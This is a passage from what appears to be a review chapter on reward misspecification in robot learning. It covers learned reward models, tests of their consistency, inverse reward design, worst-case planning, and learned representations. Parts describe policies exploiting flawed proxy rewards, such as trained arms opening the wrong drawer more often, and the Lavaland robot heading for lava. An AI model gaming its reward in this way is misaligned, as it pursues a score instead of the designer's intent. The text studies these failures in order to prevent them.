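The comparison with the simulator's record shows that the reward models caused the extra wrong-object failures. The effect also appeared on a real arm, where the original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8% of 120 trials, policies trained on Robometer in 24%, and policies trained on the simulator's record in 10%.

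Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer. On average, it gave successes 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. But the average over all runs was only 0.32, because most of the original policy's failures made little progress and scored low. Luo and colleagues explain what follows with a standard result about training that penalizes a policy for moving too far from its starting point. The best policy under such a penalty changes the probability of each run as follows:

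new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

Here k is larger when the penalty is weaker. With a small k, any kind of run whose average score is above the overall average becomes more common. Suppose for simplicity that every run gets the average score of its kind, which is about 0.18 for the remaining failures. With k = 2, successes rise from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 23%, while the low-scoring failures become less common. As k increases, the small difference between the average scores of successes (0.64) and wrong-object failures (0.61) would eventually favor successes, but in this simplified model k would have to be about 70 before successes outnumbered wrong-object failures by ten to one.

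The CoinRun test for separating goal misgeneralization from a misspecified reward checks only whether the right run scores higher. Robometer would narrowly pass the equivalent test with drawers, but training on its scores still made the arm open the wrong drawer more often, which complicates the use of this test.

Two common checks also failed to reveal the problem. The first tests how well the reward model distinguishes successes from failures. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, because most failures were easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong object, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time. The second check is whether the policy's success rate rises, and it did. Lee and colleagues had found in simulation that more accurate reward models produce more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Luo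 and colleagues' results are compatible with that finding, but show that a harmful error can become more common even as the success rate rises.

Luo and colleagues also tested their explanation on a second simulated task, in which the arm had to stack a red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. Using only runs from the untrained policy, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead the arm to stack the wrong cube more often after training. Training on Robometer raised the share of runs with this error from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two.

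They propose the same calculation as a check before training. Developers run the original policy, label each outcome, and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the runs those failures could replace. This takes a few hundred runs at most, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. The researchers tried the check on nine cases, seven of them before training, and it gave the right answer each time. Developers still have to recognize a bad outcome when they label it. Watching a few hundred videos may alert them to a failure they hadn't thought of, but only if it occurs in the rooms where they run the policy.

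Luo and colleagues also found a repair that needs no labels. After each simulated run, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, render the images again and score them with Robometer. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then gets no credit for it. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. However, the repair adds no penalty for harming other objects. If the coffee robot pushed its owner's laptop off the table, the new images would show the laptop back in place, and the damage would not lower the robot's score.

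### Rewording the instruction

A reward model that judges behaviour against an instruction should give the same score when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with 2,390 robot runs and 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. The rewordings used synonyms, changed the sentence structure, or switched between describing the action and describing the desired result. Three language models checked each rewording, and the researchers discarded it if any model found a change in meaning. In a sample that people also checked, this filter caught 24 of the 25 rewordings they thought had changed the meaning.

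Jeung and colleagues counted a contradiction when the same video received a failing grade of 1 or 2 under one wording and a passing grade of 4 or 5 under another. One model gave opposite grades for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". When the rewording switched between describing actions and describing results, grades contradicted each other on 61% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% for GPT-5.1, 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 9% and 11% for the two RoboReward models.

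Each run had an average of about nine rewordings, and one odd grade was enough to count as a contradiction. Individual rewordings changed GPT-5.1's verdict only 10% of the time. The comparison also favors RoboReward somewhat, because Jeung and colleagues built their test from the RoboReward benchmark, whose videos and grades come from the same sources as the RoboReward model's training data. Still, among models with similar average errors, those with more contradictions picked worse runs when choosing the best of several.

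### What scale has improved

Making a reward model larger has had little consistent effect. In Jeung and colleagues' test with switches between actions and results, Qwen3-VL contradicted itself on 26% of runs with 8 billion parameters, 19% with 32 billion and 26% with 235 billion. Google's Gemma 3 did worse with 27 billion parameters than with 12 billion. Liang and colleagues found that the larger version of a specialized reward model usually scored about the same as the smaller one. Training on graded robot videos made much more difference. RoboReward, which was trained this way, outperformed the network it started from.

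Liang and colleagues measured how well general models' final scores ranked attempts by completeness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.33, the more capable Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.56, and Opus 5.5, the most capable of the three, scored 0.65. Given whole videos, the same models registered 8%, 11% and 24% of setbacks, the moments at which a run goes wrong. The more capable models did better on both measures, but even Opus 5.5 missed most setbacks.

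The remaining errors don't seem specific to one robot or room. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,792 recordings of 35 two-armed tasks, some with a different robot and others with different lighting, clutter or surroundings. Some recordings began with the same mistake, which the robot then corrected, tried and failed to correct, or did not try to correct. Even models that understood the task and tracked progress well had trouble recognizing a successful recovery. Liu and colleagues report that the models' weaknesses persisted when either the robot or the surroundings changed.

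Pretraining has reduced the need to write a reward for every task, and it lets a robot learn tasks that its designers never listed. Designers must still foresee how a run can look successful and be wrong. Today's reward models are least reliable when success and failure look similar and the difference lies in a constraint, such as which drawer to open or what a cup must not touch.

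## Treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted

A faulty written reward does harm only because the robot acts on it as if it were the intended reward. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the robot instead treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. That evidence applies only to the situations she had in mind when she wrote the reward.

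In this method, the designer writes a proxy reward that works in a training environment. The robot uses that reward to infer a probability distribution over the rewards she may have intended. In a new environment, it plans cautiously, taking all the plausible rewards into account.

### Inferring the intended reward

To work backwards, the robot needs a model of how designers choose proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that the intended reward would score highly in the training environment. Let w̃ be the proxy's weights and w the intended weights. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that the robot produces when it optimizes the proxy in training. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is then

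P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

This is the Boltzmann model again, except that the designer is choosing among proxies, and β measures how good she is at it. The normalizing constant Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ̃) over every proxy she could have written, each with its own φ̃. Bayes' rule reverses the model:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The proxy affects the result only through φ̃, the behaviour it produces in training. If two proxies lead to the same behaviour there, the robot draws the same conclusions from both.

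In the coffee robot's training room, the direct path has length 2 and the detour has length 3, and the written reward gives the laptop a weight of 0. The robot starts out considering length weights of −1 and +1 and laptop weights of −5, 0 and +5, all equally likely. For simplicity, we set β to 1 and assume the designer could have written only two proxies, one leading to each path.

If the intended length weight is −1, the paths are worth −2 and −3, and the designer has a 73% chance of writing the proxy that leads to the direct path. If the weight is +1, the chance is 27%. The robot therefore becomes 73% confident that the designer wants short paths. But a room without laptops provides no evidence about the laptop weight, so its three possible values stay equally likely, including −5 and the 0 that the designer wrote.

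For a real robot, Z(w) is intractable. The designer could have written infinitely many proxies, and the robot would have to solve a planning problem to find out how it would behave under each one. It also needs a separate Z(w) for every candidate w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations:

- The robot samples a limited number of proxies, plans with each, and adds up only those terms. Including the candidate w among the proxies improved the results.
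- The robot replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, raised to the power β. This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what it would do under the proxy in training, then pretends that the designer demonstrated this behaviour β times.

### Planning with several possible rewards

Now put a laptop on the direct path, and suppose the robot has settled on a length weight of −1.

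| Laptop weight | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −7 | −3 |
| 0 | −2 | −3 |
| +5 | +3 | −3 |
| Average | −2 | −3 |
| Worst case | −7 | −3 |

If the robot maximizes its average score over the possible rewards, it still carries coffee over the laptop. This is the same as planning with the average weight, which here is the 0 that the designer wrote, so the inference doesn't change the plan. The robot takes the detour if it maximizes its worst-case score instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample rewards from the robot's distribution and choose the trajectory whose lowest score across the samples is highest.

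This caution lowers the robot's reward when the object is harmless. If the object is a newspaper and its true weight is 0, the robot loses 1 point by taking the detour. If the true weight is +5, it loses 6 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

Better starting beliefs would make some of this caution unnecessary. Few objects benefit from having coffee carried over them, so the robot could reasonably rule out the weight of +5. If −5 and 0 are then equally likely, the direct path averages −4.5, and even a robot that plans for the average case would take the detour. For a newspaper, with a 10% chance of −5 and a 90% chance of 0, the average would be −2.5, and the robot would go straight. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) suggests one source of such beliefs. It combines a vision-language model's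 prior with human videos, and infers risk from the places people avoid and the detours they take.

Worst-case planning also depends on the baseline designers choose, because rewards are meaningful only relative to one another. Suppose the designers measure every path relative to the direct one. The direct path now scores 0 whatever the laptop weight is, and the detour scores +4, −1 or −6 depending on the weight. The differences between the paths are the same as before, but the detour now has the lower worst case, so the robot goes over the laptop.

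Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's starting state, its average behaviour in training, and the range of trajectories available in the new environment. Using the starting state makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. Average training behaviour worked best in their preliminary tests. It also leads to the sensible choice in the coffee example, the detour, whose worst case is −1 compared with −5 for the direct path. They suspect it did well because their training and test maps were similar, and they expect the right reference point to vary from task to task.

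The robot can find the worst reward for a whole trajectory or separately for each step. Working step by step is more cautious, because a different reward can be the worst one at each step. It also did much better in the tests, probably because the robot had only a limited sample of rewards. The whole-trajectory method needs a single sampled reward that gives a low value to every dangerous kind of terrain, while the step-by-step method only needs some sampled reward to give a low value to each kind.

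### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid based on the story of Alice, the designer who didn't think of lava. The robot was supposed to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment had four variants.

| Variant | What the robot observes | Why lava is a danger |
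|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Training provides no evidence about the lava weight |
| Reward hacking | Indicators for grass, dirt and target from each of two sensors | Lava registers as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell, with no terrain labels | A reward fitted to the other terrains gives lava an arbitrary score |
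| Classifier features | The output of a classifier for grass, dirt and target | The classifier may label lava as a target |

In the reward-hacking variant, either sensor would have worked equally well in training. A robot that takes the proxy literally may head for lava because the sensor used in the proxy registers a target there. With inverse reward design, the robot infers that the designer could just as well have meant the other sensor, so it goes to a target that both sensors detect.

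Robots that used inverse reward design and cautious planning entered lava cells in a much smaller share of runs than robots that optimized the proxy directly. The results were about as good with raw observations as with a lava indicator, although nobody had given the robot a concept of lava. Lava produced different numbers from the familiar terrains, and rewards that penalized those numbers fitted the training behaviour as well as the proxy did.

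All the methods did worse with classifier features than with raw observations. The classifier has to assign every cell to a known type, so it is fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target, and a robot that follows the proxy is drawn to that cell. The inference is also harder with a classifier, because the robot has to find a weighted sum that reproduces the training behaviour and work out how uncertain to be about it. With raw observations, the proxy is already a weighted sum of the numbers the robot reasons about.

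These results show that the inference can produce useful doubt about terrain the designer forgot. They are weaker evidence that the resulting robot is useful, because the measure ignores whether caution keeps the robot from doing its task. A robot that never moved would also do well on it by staying out of the lava. The model of the designer also assumes that her mistakes are random, whereas real designers make systematic ones, such as judging each state separately, which Booth and colleagues observed.

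### Why the features matter so much

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method cannot be expected to work unless the robot's hypothesis space contains a reward close to the intended one. They give the example of a robot that describes terrain by its red, green and blue values. A reward that is a weighted sum of those values is unlikely to match what anyone wants from terrain.

Suppose the colour of dirt is exactly halfway between those of grass and lava. Any weighted sum of colour values must then score dirt halfway between grass and lava. If the robot learns in training that its designer prefers dirt to grass, every reward that fits this preference must score lava above dirt. Worst-case planning cannot help, because all the plausible rewards rate lava too highly.

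If the coffee robot lacks a laptop feature, every reward it considers ignores the laptop, so caution doesn't change its route.

Adding features indiscriminately creates the opposite problem. If the robot also measures the colour of the tablecloth, and the cloth was always white in training, the robot will treat a blue one as cautiously as a laptop. With enough such features, almost every real room contains something new, and a cautious robot may find no acceptable path. Inverse reward design therefore needs features that distinguish a laptop from an empty table but don't register differences nobody cares about, and it doesn't provide a way to find them.

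### Caution in larger problems

The Lavaland robot had to solve many planning problems to infer its designer's reward, which is impractical for complex tasks. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of this work. Their method learns from demonstrations, but the second approximation above turns a written reward into demonstrations anyway. Instead of guessing a reward and then planning with it, they estimate a distribution over Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted. The immediate reward follows by subtraction:

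reward = Q-value of this action − γ × (expected best Q-value at the next step)

Here γ is the discount factor. The method learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels, and Bajgar and colleagues say no earlier method that infers a full distribution over rewards had done this.

One of their smaller tests resembles the laptop problem. A robot knows the reward of every tile in a small grid except one, which lies on a shortcut to the goal. When the robot plans with average rewards, it values the shortcut at 8.0 and the longer route at 5.2, so it crosses the unknown tile. When it subtracts two standard deviations from each uncertain reward, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7, so the robot takes the longer route.

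In Bajgar and colleagues' tests on 100 random grids, however, cautious planning helped little. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible behaviour scores 100, average-case planning scored 70.8 under the true reward and cautious planning 66.9. Under the worst tenth of plausible rewards, where cautious planning was meant to do better, it scored 49.7 against 49.0, a difference well within the margin of error. A much slower method that samples rewards more accurately gained about two points on the same measure. Cautious planning depends on the unlikely, bad rewards in the distribution, and fast approximations may estimate those least accurately.

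Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst case without inferring a distribution at all. They assume that the intended reward has a known correlation r with the proxy on the states and actions of some trusted reference policy. The robot then maximizes its score under the worst reward that has this correlation. They proved that a new policy improves on the reference by at least

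r g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²)

Here g is the gain in average proxy reward, and D measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. The gain and the improvement are each measured in standard deviations of their own reward. If g = 1 and D = 2, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.2. With a correlation of 0.6, the bound is −0.2, so the new policy might be worse than the reference.

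In five simulated environments, this approach had better worst-case results than an earlier method that optimizes a single proxy and penalizes departures from the reference policy. But the guarantee applies only to situations the reference policy reaches. Elsewhere, the correlation places no limit on how low the intended reward could be. If the reference policy never carried coffee over any object, the robot must treat carrying it over a newspaper as possibly catastrophic. Someone also has to supply the correlation r, which is hard to estimate without knowing the intended reward.

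### Asking the designer

A robot that is unsure what its designer wants can also ask for more evidence. The designer might write a separate reward for each of several environments instead of one that works in all of them. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) treat each of these rewards as an observation of the same intended reward. They found that writing separate rewards was faster and easier for designers than writing a single one, and produced better results. The method worked best when each environment posed a simpler problem than the full set did.

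In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) let the robot choose which questions to ask the designer. In their example, Alice is designing a flight-shopping assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her reward penalizes price and layovers, and in training the assistant correctly buys a $7 nonstop daytime flight, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. Inverse reward design can infer only that the $7 flight was the best available. To learn more, the assistant offers Alice two deliberately imperfect rewards. With the first it would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the second an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the assistant learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

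The assistant chooses the question whose answer it expects to be most informative about the intended reward. A good question is one where the assistant cannot predict Alice's answer but Alice would have little doubt about it. The assistant can ask her to choose among a few complete rewards, as in the flight example, or it can fix most of the weights and ask her to set the others.

Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds of question with simulated designers, on flight shopping and on a grid of hot and cold objects. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and well-chosen ones did better still. In one test, the intended reward depended on combinations of features but the robot assumed a simple weighted sum. The robot became confident and still behaved badly in new environments, which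 confirmed the danger of a poor hypothesis space.

No real designer answered these questions, and people may find it hard to compare two imperfect rewards. The method also asks about only one training environment, so if that environment has no laptop, the robot learns nothing about laptops from the answers. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that the robot should choose the environments too.

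### Finding the failures before release

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) develops that idea. Designers who work by trial and error may discover a failure only once the robot is in use, so the paper's method looks for failures during development. It samples possible environments, estimates how much it would learn from the designer's reward for each, and shows her the most informative one. She revises the reward, and the process repeats.

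In the coffee example, an empty room is uninformative because the robot would take the same path under all three laptop weights. In a room with a laptop, it would take the detour under a weight of −5 and the direct path under 0 or +5, so the method would show the designer that room. If she responds with a reward that leads to the detour, the probability of −5 rises from 33% to 78%, under the same assumptions as before. The direct path then averages −5.9 and the detour −3, so the robot no longer needs worst-case planning to protect the laptop.

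He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method led to better driving in new scenes than showing the designers random scenes or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the current reward caused a crash. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards with each method. Rewards designed with He and Dragan's method caused the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road.

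The experts also rated how badly the car behaved in the proposed scenes. Some of the scenes they rated worst contained no rule violation, only behaviour such as narrowly missing another car. A search for violations, which is common in industry, would not have found them.

The method works best when the development environments include everything the robot will meet in use, so someone still has to put laptops in the simulator. The robot must also be able to represent the uncertainty that makes a scene informative. Without a laptop feature, it cannot distinguish a room with a laptop from an empty one, so it has no reason to propose that room. If the designer happens to notice the failure, she can add the feature, and the method then reinterprets all her earlier rewards with the feature included.

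*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a task much like the coffee scene. A simulated robot carries coffee across a table with a laptop, phone, camera, fruit and other objects on it. The robot samples several plausible rewards, plans a path for each, and asks a person which of two paths is better. It also rearranges the objects in simulation to find the layout where the answer would be most informative.

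With simulated users, the correlation between the rewards CRED learned and the true rewards passed 0.95 within 10 questions and reached 0.98. A method that asked about paths in one fixed layout levelled off at around 0.6. Tung and colleagues then asked 25 people six questions per task with each method. In the coffee task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with randomly generated paths and layouts, and 0.51 with the fixed layout. The difference between CRED and the random method was not statistically significant in this task, but participants found CRED's questions easier to answer.

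The study doesn't show whether people would have thought of the laptop themselves, because the researchers had told them to keep the coffee away from electronics. The search also takes a lot of computation, since the robot has to plan several paths for every layout it considers. CRED can rearrange only the objects on its list, each of which has its own feature, so if a cat isn't on the list, the robot will never ask about carrying hot coffee over one.

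## What a learned abstraction is and why it might help

CRED could learn to keep coffee away from a laptop because its designers had given it a laptop feature, and inverse reward design also needs such a feature to protect a laptop. Some roboticists therefore want robots to learn which aspects of a task matter to people before learning a reward. The robot learns an abstraction, also called a representation, which maps camera images and other raw observations to a smaller description. This description should keep what matters for the task and drop the rest.

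People use abstractions too. When the coffee robot's owner watches it cross the room, she may attend to the tilt of the mug and its distance from her laptop and ignore the tablecloth. If the robot's description leaves out the laptop, it doesn't match hers. Bobu, Peng and colleagues call this mismatch representation misalignment.

### A measure of alignment

Bobu, Peng and colleagues set out four desiderata for a robot's abstraction:

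- It captures every aspect that matters to the person, so that the robot can express the reward she has in mind.
- It leaves out irrelevant aspects, which could lead the robot to rely on spurious correlations.
- People can teach it with little time and effort.
- People can understand it.

To measure alignment, they compare two descriptions of the same situation. The robot turns its observations oR into a list of numbers φR(oR), and the person turns hers, oH, into φH(oH). Their alignment is

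ψ(φR, φH) = −min Σ ‖FᵀφR(oR) − φH(oH)‖² − λ dim(φR)

The matrix F translates the robot's description into the person's by taking weighted sums of the robot's numbers. The minimum is over all such matrices, and the sum is the total squared error of the best translation across all situations. The last term applies a penalty λ, which the designer chooses, for each number in the robot's description. Alignment is therefore high when a simple translation recovers the person's description and the robot's description is short.

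In an invented example, the owner tracks whether the mug is tilted and whether there is liquid near electronics. Each is 0 or 1, so there are four possible situations. A robot that encodes only tilt can recover tilt perfectly. Its best guess for liquid is half the value of tilt, which is wrong by 1 in one situation and by 0.5 in two others, so the total squared error is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5.

| What the robot encodes | Error | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 2 |
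|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 1.5 | −1.6 | −3.5 |
| Tilt and liquid near electronics | 0 | −0.2 | −4 |
| Both, plus eight irrelevant features | 0 | −1.0 | −20 |

When λ is 0.1, the robot that encodes exactly what the owner tracks scores best. When λ is 2, the tilt-only robot, which ignores her laptop, scores best. Above 2.5, the best robot would encode nothing. The right λ also depends on how many situations the designer includes. If each of the four situations occurred 100 times, the tilt-only robot's error would be 150, and a penalty of 2 per feature would hardly matter.

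The translation has to be linear because a more complicated one could take a great many labelled examples to learn, so a robot can have all the necessary information and still score below a perfect match. Suppose it encodes "carrying liquid" and "near electronics" separately, while the owner cares only about the combination. The best weighted sum gives each a weight of one-third and leaves an error of one-third over the four possible situations. Camera images are an extreme case because they may contain everything the owner cares about, yet no weighted sum of pixels can recover it.

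The formula penalizes the number of features regardless of how misleading they are, so the position of a bowl that always stood beside the cup in training is penalized no more than a harmless extra feature. It also has no term for whether people can understand the abstraction. Bobu, Peng and colleagues expect a good translation to make it understandable, because the robot can show the person examples labelled in her own terms. They acknowledge that they have no practical method for finding the abstraction with the highest score. One obstacle is that φH is in the person's head, and the robot can learn about it only by asking or watching her.

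### Other meanings of "abstraction" and "alignment"

In robot planning, abstractions are often predicates or skills. A predicate is a statement that is true or false, such as "the mug is on the table", and a planner uses predicates to work out which actions are possible and what they would achieve. A skill is a reusable routine, such as grasping a mug. Both help a robot find a way to complete a task, whereas the abstractions in this section help it judge which way a person would want.

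The coffee robot could have flawless predicates and skills for delivering coffee without any of them involving the laptop. Its plan would be to grasp the mug, carry it and put it down beside the owner, and both the direct path and the detour fit that plan. The two kinds of abstraction can overlap, because a predicate such as "the mug is above a laptop" could also be a feature in a reward.

Predicates and skills can be incomplete too. Bobu, Peng and colleagues discuss hierarchical task networks, which divide a task into smaller and smaller tasks, down to basic actions called primitives. If a primitive in the best plan fails, the network may not contain enough information for the robot to recover. Some methods learn primitives and hierarchies from data, but most of them still start from some primitives that people specified by hand.

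"Alignment" has other meanings. *HARP-VLA* (2026) trains a network to give similar features to paired videos of a human and a robot, so that the robot can learn from human videos. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) measures whether episodes that look similar to a model also involve similar movements of the robot's hand. This measure correlated with task success across three families of models, so it offers a quick way to choose which models to test first. But a robot could have either kind of alignment and still carry coffee over a laptop, because neither involves what the owner cares about.

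### Four types of representation

Bobu, Peng and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and sorted robots' representations into four types.

| Type | What it contains | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Everything the sensors record | Loses no information | Needs a huge and varied set of training data |
| Feature set | Separate measures, such as height above the table | Easy to read, and efficient if complete | May lack a feature that matters |
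| Embedding | A short list of numbers that a network learns together | Compact, with no need to name features | May keep the wrong information, and is harder to read |
| Graph | Objects, tasks or variables, and the links between them | Easy to read | Takes a lot of work to build, and may lack something that matters |

A robot that learns directly from raw observations must work out what matters from the task data alone, and it can need thousands of demonstrations per task to perform well across a wide range of conditions. A feature set makes learning much faster because each feature adds only one number to learn, but a missing feature causes errors like those the coffee robot made when route length was its only feature.

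Embeddings can be learned with or without human judgments. Without them, designers train a network on a proxy task, one whose result nobody needs, such as reconstructing the camera image or predicting how the scene will change. They then keep the compact description the network develops in training. This requires no effort from users, but the description may not capture what they care about. For example, tilting a mug changes few pixels, so a network could reconstruct an image of the kitchen quite well without encoding the tilt. Human judgments make the embedding more likely to contain the right information, but they take people's time.

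Graphs include knowledge graphs, which could link "mug" to "table" by the relation "on top of", and Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of one variable depends on others. The number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so 10 objects form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. Methods that learn these structures from data reduce the work, but they often need more data or produce results that are harder to read.

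The review's main conclusion is that more structure improves alignment if the structure is right, but always requires more human effort. People put that effort into collecting data for raw observations, building the representation for feature sets and graphs, and finding good proxy tasks or giving judgments for embeddings.

### Do people judge by a few aspects?

The case for spending this effort on abstractions depends on four claims: that people judge an unfamiliar situation by a few aspects, that the same aspects matter in many conditions, that teaching them to a robot takes less work than teaching it every task, and that a reward the robot builds on them stays correct when conditions change.

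Experiments provide good evidence that people simplify when they plan. Ho and colleagues had people find their way through mazes to test a model called value-guided construal. In this model, people decide which obstacles to include in their mental picture of the maze by weighing how much including each one would improve the plan against the effort of keeping it in mind. People's awareness and memory of the obstacles varied as the model predicted.

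Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed those data and ran a new experiment. They found that people's simplifications also depend on where the obstacles are. In mazes with seven obstacles, awareness of one obstacle rose with awareness of its two nearest neighbours (regression coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29) and fell with awareness of the two farthest (−0.13 each). This held after the researchers accounted for how useful each obstacle was to the plan. Irrelevant obstacles near relevant ones therefore tended to be included in people's descriptions. The size of this effect varied considerably from person to person.

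These results support the claim that people attend to only part of a scene, but they complicate the goal of matching a person's description. If the owner notices a newspaper because it is next to her laptop, a robot that copied her attention exactly would encode the newspaper too. The mazes tested how people plan their own routes, and a person judging a robot may attend to different things. She may also overlook something she would care about if it were damaged.

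### Do the same aspects matter in different conditions?

A person can want opposite things in different conditions and still care about the same aspects of a task. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from a coffee task. An owner may want a robot to carry her favorite mug close to the table in case it slips, but well above the table when steam from a meal makes it hard for the robot to see. She may want a full mug kept away from her laptop, but a small espresso placed near it to leave the rest of the table clear. The weights on height and laptop distance switch sign, but the robot needs the same two features throughout.

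*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) argues that the weights often don't need to change either. When a stove heats up, a person's concern for safety stays the same, but the robot's distance from the stove becomes more important. The robot therefore learns calibrated features, which adjust each basic feature to its context. When the stove is off, for example, the calibrated distance feature should have the same value at every distance.

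In the earlier example with two paths and a laptop weight of −5, suppose the calibrated laptop feature is 1 when the mug is full and 0 when it is empty. With a full mug, the direct path still scores −7 and the detour −3, so the robot takes the detour. With an empty mug, the direct path scores −2, so the robot takes it, even though neither weight has changed. A robot without this calibration would take the detour in both cases.

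Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also found that people differ on how context should affect a robot's behavior. They asked 12 people to teach a robot how the sharpness of a utensil and the heat of a stove should affect the distances it keeps. For the distance from a person, six participants shared a general preference and the other six described five variations of it. For the distance from the stove, seven shared a preference and five had unique ones. So the same features can be useful to many people, but a robot calibrated to one household's preferences could easily be wrong in another.

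It is harder to test whether the aspects a robot has learned will be enough in conditions nobody has examined. In all the examples above, the researchers knew which aspects would recur. If a cat is asleep on the table, the owner may care about something that has never affected her earlier judgments.

### Are aspects cheaper to teach than tasks?

Demonstrations are an inefficient way to teach an aspect because each one has many possible explanations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup around a laptop. From that demonstration alone, the robot could infer that she likes curved paths or wants the cup upright. If it already had a feature for distance from the laptop, it could work out her preference much more quickly.

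The amount of human input needed to teach that feature depends on the feature and the method. In their experiments, an expert could teach a real robot arm about its height above a table or its distance from a laptop with as few as four short recordings. More complex features, such as one that penalized moving between two objects, took more. *SIRL* instead learns all the features together, from people's judgments of which trajectories are similar. On a simulated arm, 100 judgments were too few to be useful, and *SIRL* showed its clearest advantage with 1,000.

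The features only have to be taught once, so the benefit depends on how many tasks share them. Suppose the features take 100 answers to teach and each task then takes 10 more, while learning a task from scratch takes 50. Teaching the features first requires more answers in total for one or two tasks, but fewer for three or more. A robot that only carries coffee might not learn enough tasks to make up for the initial teaching, but a general household robot probably would.

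Published figures can leave out part of the effort of learning an abstraction. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that, with simulated users, their method needed a tenth as many preference questions as its competitors to reach the same accuracy. That figure excludes the 100 or 300 answers each method had already used to learn its representation. All the methods used the same number of those answers, so the comparison between them is fair, but it doesn't establish that teaching a single task takes a tenth as many answers in total. Somebody also had to give the robot basic features that people could understand to start with.

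Some aspects may be difficult to teach however much effort people put in. *CIVIL* notes that people cannot easily put everything they rely on into words, including visual cues they use unconsciously. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues suggest that people might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. The participants in their study taught only features the researchers had described to them, so the study doesn't show how well people can teach a concern they have never had to spell out.

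### Does this only move the need for foresight?

The most serious objection is that designers who use abstractions must still predict deployment conditions. If they specify features by hand, they must foresee which features will matter, and if they train an embedding on a proxy task, they must foresee which task will make the network keep the right information. Another approach, meta-learning, trains a robot on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones, but somebody has to choose training tasks that resemble the ones to come. Bobu, Peng and colleagues raise this objection themselves, writing about meta-learning that "we now trade hand-crafting features for hand-crafting task distributions".

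They propose that the people who use a robot teach it the abstraction directly. An abstraction is smaller than a task and several tasks can share it, so they expect this to take less supervision overall. They also want a robot to detect when its description cannot explain what a person does, and want people to be able to inspect and correct that description before the robot acts on it. In her thesis, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu (2023) argues that robots should treat people as active participants who help find a shared description. She points out that a fixed set of recorded behaviour cannot cover every person, environment and task.

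This works well when the person can notice a problem in time, because people can recognize a danger in front of them more easily than they can list every danger in advance. The coffee robot's designers may never have thought of laptops, but the owner can see hers on the table and teach the robot about it before the mug gets there.

Teaching a robot abstractions reduces how much its designers have to foresee, but someone must still be there and paying attention to reveal what is missing, or the robot must know when to ask. Nobody was inside the Waymo car that drove into flood water. A robot can also mistake a missing feature for noise in the person's input, which Bobu, Peng and colleagues consider a particular problem with inexperienced users. More data would help it tell the two apart, but a robot that is already carrying the coffee may not have time to collect it.

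### Does a reward built on learned aspects carry over?

Bobu, Peng and colleagues found only a few studies that had measured alignment, none of which included graphs. They report that Tucker and colleagues found that an embedding trained on a mixture of human task data and proxy tasks could be up to 60% better aligned than raw observations.

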